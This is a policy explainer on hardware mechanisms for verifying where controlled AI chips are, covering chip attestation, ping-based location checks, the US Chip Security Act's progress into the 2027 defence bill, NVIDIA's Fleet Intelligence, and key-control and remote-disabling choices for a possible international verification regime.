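# From National Chip Security Mandates to Jointly Governed Verification

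## What chip security features do and what joint verification requires

A chip security mechanism is a software, firmware, hardware or physical measure that helps show whether a controlled AI chip is where it should be. The phrase comes from the Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require such measures on exported chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Smugglers evade the restrictions, and officials have few ways to trace a chip after it leaves the seller.

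The same measures might later help states verify each other's compliance with an AI agreement. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed using them for export enforcement in the near term and for international agreements later. The later use calls for a mutual regime, in which every party's chips, including its own domestic ones, face the same checks. The two uses share many of the same mechanisms but differ in who controls them.

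### AI chips and how they reach buyers

An AI chip is a processor that does the arithmetic of AI models, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, by running many operations at once. Many AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for video games. Data centre operators mount these chips in servers and link thousands together to train a large model.

NVIDIA, an American company, designs the chips that supply most of the world's AI computing power, according to the research group Epoch AI. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, using equipment from ASML in the Netherlands and a few other firms. AMD, Google, Amazon and China's Huawei also design their own chips. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give this concentration as one reason hardware is a promising place to apply rules. They also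 cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule on them could have little effect on the rest of the electronics industry.

Sales are much less concentrated than production. NVIDIA sells chips directly to the companies that will use them, to server builders such as Super Micro and Dell, and through distributors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a guide first published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how a handful of large distributors pass chips to a diffuse network of small resellers around the world, which sell them to the final customers. American law holds NVIDIA or a server builder responsible for a later diversion only if it had "knowledge" of the plan, although a company may not deliberately avoid finding out. Foreign resellers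 are liable too, but tracing a chip through them would require access to company records abroad, and perhaps visits.

Visits have their own weaknesses. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men affiliated with Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Chip security mechanisms mostly rely on secrets inside the silicon, which are much harder to copy than a sticker.

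### How a chip attests to what it is

An attestation is a signed statement that a chip produces about its identity, state or firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls the chip). The chip signs it with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Private keys are held in the root of trust, the small part of the chip on which every other security claim depends. The verifier is the party or server that receives attestations and judges whether they are valid.

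*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) reconstructs the procedure for NVIDIA's H100 chip, and *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the same exchange from the verifier's side. In outline, the procedure is as follows.

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into the chip. NVIDIA also issues a certificate, a signed document that vouches for the matching public key.
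2. When the chip starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before running it. It then combines its secret with a measurement of the firmware (a short digital fingerprint of the code) to derive a second key, the attestation key. The device identity key signs a certificate for this new key.
3. The verifier sends a challenge containing a fresh random number.
4. The chip returns a report that contains the random number and a set of measurements, signed with the attestation key. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot pass off an old report as a current one.
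5. The verifier follows the certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate, of which it keeps its own copy in case the one supplied with the chip's software is false. It asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has lost its validity, and checks the signature on the report.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with the values that NVIDIA publishes for that version of the firmware and driver, and records the outcome.

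The record is short. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* documentation page lists entries such as whether the random number matched, which firmware and driver versions the chip was running, and whether the measurements agreed with the reference values.

NVIDIA already offers this commercially in a service called Fleet Intelligence, which collects signed evidence from customers' chips, checks it on NVIDIA's own servers, and shows the owner a pass or fail, daily or on demand. The service's attestation works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older H100 generation. Customers choose whether to install the software, and when NVIDIA announced it, the company said its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

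Passing an attestation check shows that a genuine chip was running unaltered firmware when the challenge arrived. Such a check would have been enough to expose the dummy servers, which had no working chip to answer the challenge. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using attestation to confirm what an inspector reads off a label. Passing does not show where the chip is or what it has been computing.

Several other keys matter besides the two in the steps above. All the maker's certificates depend on its root key. The holder of the firmware-signing key decides which low-level software a chip will accept. Some proposals add a licence key, whose holder would issue the permits a chip needs to keep running at full capacity.

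### How timing bounds a chip's location

Ping-based location verification adds a clock to this exchange. A trusted server at a known place, often called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time ÷ 2)

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the request, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* also gives a more cautious limit for an adversary with radio or satellite links. It uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so the same reply puts the chip within 1,500 km. Each server's limit defines a circle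 around it, and with several servers, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

A quick reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is some nine times further away. For 356 milliseconds, the formula gives a maximum distance of 35,600 km, which doesn't rule out any place on Earth.

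An owner who deliberately delays replies can therefore only make the chip's location less certain, and a regulator can respond by refusing to clear any chip that replies too slowly. That policy would penalize honest owners with poor connections. Based on experiments with real network delays, IAPS expects that a test using the speed of light in a vacuum would often fail to clear nearby chips, perhaps in more than half of cases.

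How much this matters depends on geography. To enforce export controls, a verifier only has to establish that a chip is outside a forbidden country, not exactly where it is. A few servers could do that for most of South America or Western Europe. But a server in Gdansk, Poland, would need to receive the chip's reply within about 1 millisecond to rule out Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave roughly 100 km away.

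The more serious weakness is that the timing test locates whichever device signed the reply, which may not be the chip itself. O'Gara and colleagues explain that an owner who could extract a chip's private key could load it onto another device near the server and move the real chip anywhere. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by hardware fingerprints instead of stored keys, and report up to 100% accuracy in recognising the same chip again, though only in small-scale tests. An attacker could also take over the servers and falsify their clocks.

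Within these limits the method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that firmware development would cost under $1 million and the server network between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. They also note that a chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot reply, so the method gives no information between export and installation. NVIDIA is developing a version that uses servers it runs itself.

### Five questions between a national mandate and a mutual regime

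Officials enforcing export rules check whether a foreign buyer still has the chips it was allowed to buy. Verifying a treaty means checking whether every state, including the one that designs the chips, is keeping to agreed limits across all its chips. Export rules alone bind only the buyer because they don't cover the seller's own chips.

Avellar and Grunewald regard export controls as a chance to test mechanisms that broader agreements could use. That seems right for tracking location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists ping-based tracking among the tools for a treaty, though it rates the method's precision as relatively low. But a treaty might also limit what chips compute, and the features built for export controls are of little help with that. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 mechanisms and found that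 those a treaty needs most, such as on-chip meters of computation, are also the least mature. Designs such as the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a proposed tamper-protected processor beside the AI chip, are meant to fill this gap.

Joint verification also faces different opponents. A smuggler usually wants to avoid discovery, but IAPS classes the harder cases of treaty verification as contests with "openly adversarial" actors, who have large resources and do not mind being noticed. CNAS warned that companies do not typically design the commercial versions of these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

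Better hardware would not settle the question of control. Five questions show the difference between what chip security features do and what joint verification requires. Here, a "covered chip" is any AI chip powerful enough to fall under a given rule or agreement.

| Question | National mandate on exports | Mutual regime |
|---|---|---|
| Whose chips are covered? | Those sold abroad | Every party's covered chips, at home and abroad |
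| Who writes the specification? | The exporting government and its chipmakers | The parties together |
| Who holds the keys? | The chipmaker, under its own country's laws | No single party |
| Who sees the data? | The chipmaker and the exporting government | Every party, within agreed limits |
| Who judges a violation? | The exporting government | A joint body or an agreed procedure |

The plainest difference is which chips are covered. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of the chips it designs for itself. American export rules don't cover those chips when they are in American data centres, and they don't cover the chips that Huawei designs and sells within China. A mutual regime would have to cover both.

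The specification defines what a chip measures, how it reports those measurements, and which values count as good. NVIDIA currently decides all of this for its own products and keeps much of the design closed. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from patents, driver code and intercepted messages, and some of it remained unclear. A cloud customer who trusts NVIDIA can accept this, but a rival government would be relying on a system it could not inspect.

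Whoever controls the root key could certify a false chip as genuine, and whoever controls the firmware-signing key could change what every chip reports. NVIDIA states that it supports only its own attestation certificates for its networking and switch devices. Ansari argues that the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states will not accept a single party having that much leverage. One answer is a threshold signature, which requires at least k of n key holders to take part.

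Data about chips is sensitive even when it doesn't show what the chips are used for. A list of chip locations reveals where data centres are, and some of those may be military. An exporting government can demand this data as a condition of sale. In a mutual regime, each party would have to disclose its own data and would want to reveal no more than verification requires.

Someone must judge whether a pass or fail result indicates a violation. A chip that stops replying may have been smuggled, or its owner may have unplugged it for repair. *RFC 9334*, a reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues from the body that develops internet standards, separates the verifier, which assesses the evidence, from the "relying party", which decides how to respond. Under a national mandate, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, can investigate and impose civil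 penalties on its own authority. Between rival states, the one under suspicion would have little reason to accept a verdict that the other reached alone.

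## The American chip security mandate in December 2026

The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require checks on whether exported AI chips have gone to forbidden destinations. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. The final wording is not yet public, so the best guide is the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version has longer deadlines than the original bill and leaves most technical choices to the department.

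### How much smuggling there is

Smugglers have kept evading the export restrictions that the United States has imposed since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

The true figure could be quite different. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum, and researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS have built statistical models to estimate the rest. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that much depends on whether 50% or 90% of the trade is still hidden. The total is twice what investigators have found if 50% is hidden, and ten times if 90% is.

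The routes vary too. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to identify three likely pathways into China. The findings cover purchases by universities, shipment through Southeast Asia, and the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer already under American scrutiny. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

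The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks for such schemes using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to buyers. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the bureau's resources are so limited that cracking down on smuggling has proved almost impossible. Location checks could help its existing investigators decide where to look.

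### What the bill would require

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025. Huizenga's House version, the *Chip Security Act*, called for location verification on every covered chip before export. It defined covered chips by their export-control classifications and included computers that contain them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March 2026 committee version and compares it with the original. Rehman is a blogger who claims no legal expertise, but the quoted passages show the main changes.

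| Provision | May 2025 text | March 2026 committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | A mechanism that implements location verification | A mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern |
| Deadline for it | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Acceptable methods | Any "feasible and appropriate" technique for verifying location | About four options, including on-site audits or inventories and ping-based checks; Commerce decides |
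| What triggers a report to BIS | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Failure of a mechanism to confirm that a chip has not gone astray, including evidence of tampering |
| Deadline for the reporting rule | 180 days | One year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due within one year | Due within two years |
| Requiring stronger mechanisms | Commerce "shall", within two years of the study, if it finds them appropriate | Commerce "may", within two years of the study |
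| Record of each chip's location and user | Optional | Optional |

The largest change is in what counts as a mechanism. Under the March version, Commerce could accept periodic audits at the buyer's site instead of any feature inside the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based signals. A company attestation is the firm's own statement about its chips, which is much weaker evidence than a message signed by the chip.

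Rehman objects that the word "periodic" does not require surprise inspections, so a buyer with notice could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. The objection is fair, though Commerce could fix the problem in the rule.

The March version is stricter in one respect. The original text required exporters to report only credible information that something was wrong. The newer text makes a failed check itself reportable, after the exporter has had reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. The government would therefore eventually learn that a chip had stopped responding, even if nobody knew why.

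The deadlines are long by the standards of AI development. If the bill became law in December 2026 with the March deadlines, the basic requirement could come as late as December 2027, the study as late as December 2028 and any stronger mechanisms as late as December 2030. Rehman assumes that industry pressure led to the extensions. There is also a practical reason to allow one year instead of 180 days, since Avellar and Grunewald chose methods for their guide that they expected to take about a year each to implement.

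"Stronger mechanisms" could mean features far more intrusive than a location check. The May 2025 House text required Commerce to examine ways to prevent tampering, to verify what a chip is computing, and to change how a chip works if someone acquired it illegally. The department had to estimate each method's cost, its effect on performance, the risk of new vulnerabilities, and how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat it at scale. Yearly reviews would follow for three more years, with recommendations on relaxing export rules for chips that had the features.

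The March version leaves Commerce to decide:

- which of the permitted methods an exporter may use, and whether to insist on one of them
- how accurate and how frequent the checks must be
- how long an exporter has to repair a failed mechanism before reporting it
- whether to keep a record of where exported chips are and who uses them
- whether to require stronger mechanisms at all.

Both versions apply when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. They would therefore not cover most chips already running abroad unless those chips changed hands or moved again.

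### How the bill reached the defence package

Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, which makes it attractive to lawmakers with measures that might fail alone. The House approved its version of the 2027 bill, H.R. 8800, on July 22 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). House and Senate leaders then agreed to add three export-control bills to the final package. The last approval they needed was from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, and he gave it on December 3 (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). According to Politico, this was the first time Scott had signaled support (quoted in Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

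The other two bills are the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act's requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that the negotiators kept the March version's choice of methods. They have not yet published the package, so this is an inference.

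Passage looks likely but not certain. On the day of Scott's endorsement, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted an advocate for AI regulation who put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing as high as 65%. In the same article, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. However, in 2025 NVIDIA lobbied with White House backing to remove a different chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, from the same kind of package.

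### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA is already introducing its own tracking requirement. On November 30, 2026, it announced that its previously optional Fleet Intelligence service would become compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU computing) outside the United States. The tool is free and monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The estimated number of chips smuggled into China over two years is about four times that.

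According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA has not said when neoclouds must comply, which chip generations the rule covers, or what happens to a company that refuses. NVIDIA will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. One reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that the new American rules were "another hurdle", but that the firm would gladly adopt the software if it helped customers get approval.

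To use the service, an operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. NVIDIA says the agent only reads data and cannot change the server's settings. The company publishes the agent's source code so that customers can check this. The agent streams information about power, temperature, errors and software versions to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system assesses location from this data and communication delays.

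The evidence is weaker for chips older than Blackwell, for which NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* offers no signed attestation. According to its release notes, an update extended the service to the A100 and other earlier models. For all these older chips, NVIDIA has to rely on an agent running on a server that the owner controls, and a smuggler would have a reason to interfere with the agent.

NVIDIA receives the data first. A customer's staff can see it by logging in with NVIDIA accounts, and they need a team that their administrator has enabled, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. Cloud providers can set alerts on equipment that their tenants use, and the tenants can set their own. Customers can also download the data through a programming interface or request an inventory report digitally signed by NVIDIA.

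Customers can use the service to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA has not said whether BIS will receive data in other ways. The governments of the countries where the chips operate have no announced role.

### Objections from industry and security specialists

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said NVIDIA representatives told him during technical discussions that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review.

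Foster also said that they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. The claim therefore rests on one supporter's memory of private talks. Still, NVIDIA's announcement about neoclouds makes it hard to argue that checking location is infeasible in general, though the checks might still fail against someone determined to cheat.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, arguing against the 2025 text, makes the fullest security objection. Chipmakers would probably sell the same designs at home and in allied countries, so a flaw in the mechanism could expose the locations of chips in government, military and business systems. If the mechanism could also disable a chip, an attacker might use it to shut down hospitals or critical infrastructure. The Center cites the Clipper chip as a precedent. The US National Security Agency developed this encryption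 device in 1993 with built-in access for the government. A researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in that access the next year, and hardly any commercial products used the chip.

Supporters reply that this confuses a location check with a backdoor. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says that ping-based software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and would not let anyone see the models or data on it. It adds that companies such as NVIDIA already collect more revealing information about their customers. This answer is convincing for the ping itself but less so for the later stages of the bill, since the 2025 text asked Commerce to study workload verification and changes to a chip's functionality.

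Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. His plan gives critics some basis for expecting location checks to lead to remote control.

Location checks are useful for the case the bill targets, a chip that is physically in China. They can't show who is using a chip elsewhere or for what, so some critics doubt that location is worth knowing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. BIS has tried to narrow this gap with its November 2026 rules on remote access, which require a licence to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

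The two camps also disagree about how the mandate would affect foreign sales. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects extra components, power use and privacy worries to push foreign buyers towards Chinese suppliers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund thinks exports would grow, because officials could approve more sales if they could detect diversion. Neither offers much evidence. The claim about extra components looks weak for ping-based checks, which Avellar and Grunewald expect to need only a firmware update.

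### CSET's comparison of tracking methods

The most systematic test of these arguments is *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 CSET study by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Feldgoise described it in the interview with Tavenner. The researchers reviewed five families of methods:

- physical inspections, in which someone visits the chips
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
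- geolocation mechanisms, which use satellite positioning (GPS), the layout of the networks a chip connects to, or the timing of pings.

They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others all failed on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. The researchers recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

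The March version of the bill would let Commerce accept inventories, but inventory management tools are among the methods that CSET found insufficiently secure. An inspector's in-person inventory might meet CSET's standard, but a list compiled by the owner's software probably would not. Fleet Intelligence is partly an inventory tool, so how well it would meet the standard depends on how much NVIDIA relies on signed evidence and timing.

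The researchers then compared the costs of the two methods that qualified. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Ping-based checks detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. The ranking is strong because it held under all the assumptions they tried. The simulations don't show how many smuggled chips ping-based checks would catch in practice, because that depends partly on the size of the smuggling trade, which nobody can measure.

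CSET's Feldgoise said that ping-based checks have "serious limitations" and that physical inspections remain useful for following up on what they find. Voltgrid News, relaying another outlet's summary, reports that CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell nearby data centres apart reliably. In optical fibre, a signal covers 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even small delays can distort the result. The checks also cannot show who is using a chip, and well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted.

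Feldgoise expects that chips appearing in the wrong place would give investigators leads, and that smugglers would have to spend money to defeat the checks. Feldgoise thinks no one can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. These are sensible aims for an agency trying to disrupt large smuggling rings, but too modest for checking a well-resourced rival's compliance with a treaty.

### Who would control the American system

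Like other export rules, the mandate would cover only chips that leave the United States or move between or within foreign countries. If chipmakers built the same feature into every chip, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy fears, chips in American data centres would technically support the same checks, but the mandate would not require their owners to let anyone run them.

Commerce would write the rules. The March version requires it to consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy on the basic requirement, and the public on the reporting rule. Chipmakers would then decide many of the technical details in their own products, as NVIDIA has with Fleet Intelligence.

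The 2025 text does not mention cryptographic keys, and an exporter that relied on audits would not need any. If a company used signed evidence, the chipmaker would keep the keys by default. In Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA already controls the keys behind both the chip's evidence and the signed report that a customer might give an auditor.

The chipmaker and the operator would see the most data, and BIS would see what it obtained through reports and audits. BIS could see much more if Commerce used its option to record the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a later treaty. The record would be a useful starting point for counting chips abroad, but a rival would have no reason to accept it as complete without a way to check it.

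BIS would also judge violations. If a mechanism failed, the exporter would have a chance to repair it before the report went to BIS, which would decide whether to investigate. The reporting rule gives the buyer's government no part in that decision, even when the chips are on its territory.

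## Drafting a national rule that other states can later join

The final American law will probably leave most technical choices to the Commerce Department, and those choices will affect whether another state could join the system. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, proposed adding a version of the Chip Security Act to the House defence bill. It gave Commerce 270 days to propose regulations and a year to complete them. If the final law keeps those deadlines and takes effect in December 2026, the proposals will be due by about September 2027.

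Whoever drafts a national rule faces eight main choices, and some are much harder to undo than others. A regulator can amend a rule in months, and a chipmaker can send out new firmware, but anything built into the silicon stays there until the owner scraps the chip.

### The case for a fast, closed rule

Smugglers are moving chips now, and a single government can act without waiting for other states to agree. Rehman wants Commerce to move well ahead of its deadlines, fearing that AI could become catastrophically dangerous before even the basic mechanisms arrive in December 2027.

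It also helps to keep secret where the landmark servers are, what delay triggers an inspection and when the auditors will come, because a smuggler who knows these things can plan around them.

A closed system is also cheaper at first, because it can rely on the chipmaker's existing keys and servers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the cost of designing a leading AI chip at more than $500 million and the typical time for a major hardware change at two to three years from concept to validation. A rule that requires only firmware changes avoids most of that wait. If no treaty ever comes, a government will have wasted whatever it spent preparing for one.

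The case against starting with a national rule is that first versions tend to stay. Companies build products and contracts around them, and other governments judge the whole system by them. Beijing has already denounced the chip measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). CSIS recommends that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) review feasibility with industry and allies before any mandate. That would be slower, but more countries might accept the result.

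Speed and openness conflict seriously in only some of the eight choices. A rule drafted quickly does lasting damage mainly when it locks in hardware or gives one government a power that others wouldn't trust it to give up. On most other points, a drafter can start with the closed option and open it later.

### Fixed or replaceable root keys

The choice of keys is the hardest to undo. The factory typically records them in fuses, tiny links in the silicon that are burned to store a value and cannot be restored. One stored value is the chip's device identity key, and another determines whose signature new firmware must carry.

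Firmware sits in rewritable memory. If it contains an error, the chipmaker writes a corrected version, signs it and sends it to owners, and their chips accept it because the signature matches. An update can change what a chip measures, how often it reports and which servers it answers, but it cannot remove the original key holder's final say over updates, because the chip checks every update against the fused key.

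Designers can avoid this problem by including spare key slots and a fuse that disables the first key. This requires extra design and testing, and it gives attackers a new target, since anyone who could trigger a key replacement could take over the chip. A single fixed key is simpler and probably safer against smugglers, but it rules out shared control of every chip that carries it, even if the parties later want to cooperate.

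The device identity key is less of an obstacle. A new authority could issue fresh certificates for existing chips, though it would have to trust that the chipmaker had kept no copies of the chips' keys.

Flawed firmware cannot always be corrected, because owners have to install the update and some may try to restore the old version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the H100's protection against such rollbacks is probably too weak, so an agreement might need new chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives a more pessimistic assessment. It says the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, and that fixing flawed ones could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

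### How long a mistake in the keys lasts

Suppose a government approves a key scheme that no other state could accept, and corrects it for new chips three years later. If chips last five years and annual sales are flat, the stock at the end of year five will contain five equal yearly batches. Three of them, or 60% of the chips, will use the old key scheme.

If sales double every year, the batches are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, 31 in all. The first three add up to 7, so the old chips make up only about 23%. More generally, if sales grow by a factor g each year and the mistake lasts n years, then at the end of year five:

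old share = (gⁿ − 1) ÷ (g⁵ − 1)

For flat sales, where g is 1, the share is simply n ÷ 5.

The result depends heavily on when the parties need the chips. The table shows the share of the stock with the faulty keys each year, assuming that sales followed the same pattern before the rule. At the end of years three and four, the rest of the stock includes chips that predate the rule, which may have the same fault.

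| End of year | Flat sales | Sales double yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (correction) | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | 60% | 45% |
| 5 | 60% | 23% |
| 6 | 40% | 10% |
| 7 | 20% | 3% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% |

Fast growth therefore makes an early mistake less serious, as long as somebody corrects it and the parties can wait. This is a point in favour of the fast rule. But if states wanted an agreement in the year of the correction, nearly all their chips would have the wrong keys.

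Growth also makes each further year of delay increase the old share by a larger proportion. If sales double yearly, the old share at the end of year five is 10% when the correction comes after two years, 23% after three and 48% after four. If sales are flat, it is 40%, 60% and 80%. A drafter who expects rapid growth should therefore worry more about the date of the second version than about the first version.

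The American deadlines would allow a gap of exactly this length between the basic requirement and any stronger mechanisms, and neither deadline requires anyone to change the keys.

Percentages can also make the problem look smaller than it is. In the doubling example there are 7 units of old chips, compared with 3 when sales are flat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and 23% of that is about 4.6 million. The largest data centres that O'Gara and colleagues described in 2025 were to hold hundreds of thousands of chips each. Because newer chips are faster, the old ones would make up a smaller share of total computing power than of the chip count, but a state that wanted to cheat could choose to use the old ones.

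Other methods could cover part of this gap. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to enter an agreement through initial declarations, and note that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to an owning company. Measuring power and network traffic from outside the chip might then verify hardware that has no trustworthy keys, though they leave open whether this would always work.

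### Reporting only or remote disabling

Ping-based checks only report a chip's location and, as *5G CATS* (2026) points out, leave enforcement to the exporter, the regulator or an inspector. The paper proposes building enforcement into the chip and using 5G signals to establish its location.

A chip could enforce rules in several ways. A kill switch stops it on command, a geofence lets it run only if it can prove it is in an approved area, and an operating licence expires unless renewed. CNAS favours licences, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically, and suggests starting with a firmware version on chips exported to places where diversion is likely.

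A smuggled chip would soon become useless even if no investigator found it, which is a large advantage for an agency as short of staff as BIS. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that companies could also keep selling to third countries that might otherwise face export controls, if regulators could locate chips and deactivate those in forbidden countries.

A national chip security mandate can make foreign buyers trust the chips less. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. They cited claims by American experts that such chips could reveal their location or be shut down remotely, and NVIDIA denied that any backdoor existed. CSIS, which recounts the episode, compares it to the case of the F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly out of concern about American control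 through its software.

The ability to disable chips is much easier to add than to withdraw. If the root of trust is good enough, a government can add a licence requirement later through firmware. If it drops an existing requirement, buyers know that whoever holds the firmware-signing key could always restore it. A rule limited to reporting therefore lets a government add disabling later or leave it out. CNAS notes that chips can carry the necessary features before anyone uses them, but a rival may object to a dormant switch almost as strongly as to an active one.

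A treaty might not need remote disabling. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four include kill switches and three include firmware licences, while seven include on-site inspectors. If every covered chip is in a monitored facility, the operator of each facility can cut power to all its chips from a single point.

The argument changes if several states share control of the chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe flexHEG chips that would enforce rules that only a set of key states, or a large majority of participants, could change. Even a powerful state would then find it hard to abandon the agreement alone. But Petrie and colleagues argue that chips set up only for verification would give governments no new coercive power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT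 for AI* (2025) describes a simpler arrangement, in which a processor on the chip must keep receiving signed certificates from a counterparty. A national rule could leave room for either arrangement, but it should not give one government sole control in the meantime.

Drafters also need to watch for requirements that would give someone the power to disable chips, even if they aren't described that way. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips should stop working unless they receive a firmware update regularly, for example every three months. This would solve the problem of owners who refuse updates, but it would also let whoever signs the updates shut down every chip by withholding one.

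A less threatening form of disabling is tamper response, in which the chip wipes its own keys if someone opens the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper circuit separate from the processor that handles messages, so that nobody could trigger the wipe remotely.

### Exports only or domestic chips too

Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to apply the rules to chips in the United States. Leaving out these chips spares American companies the paperwork and keeps any flaw in the mechanism from exposing domestic data centres.

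Congress could later extend the rule to domestic chips, but this would only work if those chips had the right hardware. The rule could therefore require the same hardware in every covered chip, wherever it is sold, but require reports only from chips abroad. This adds little to the cost if makers sell the same design everywhere.

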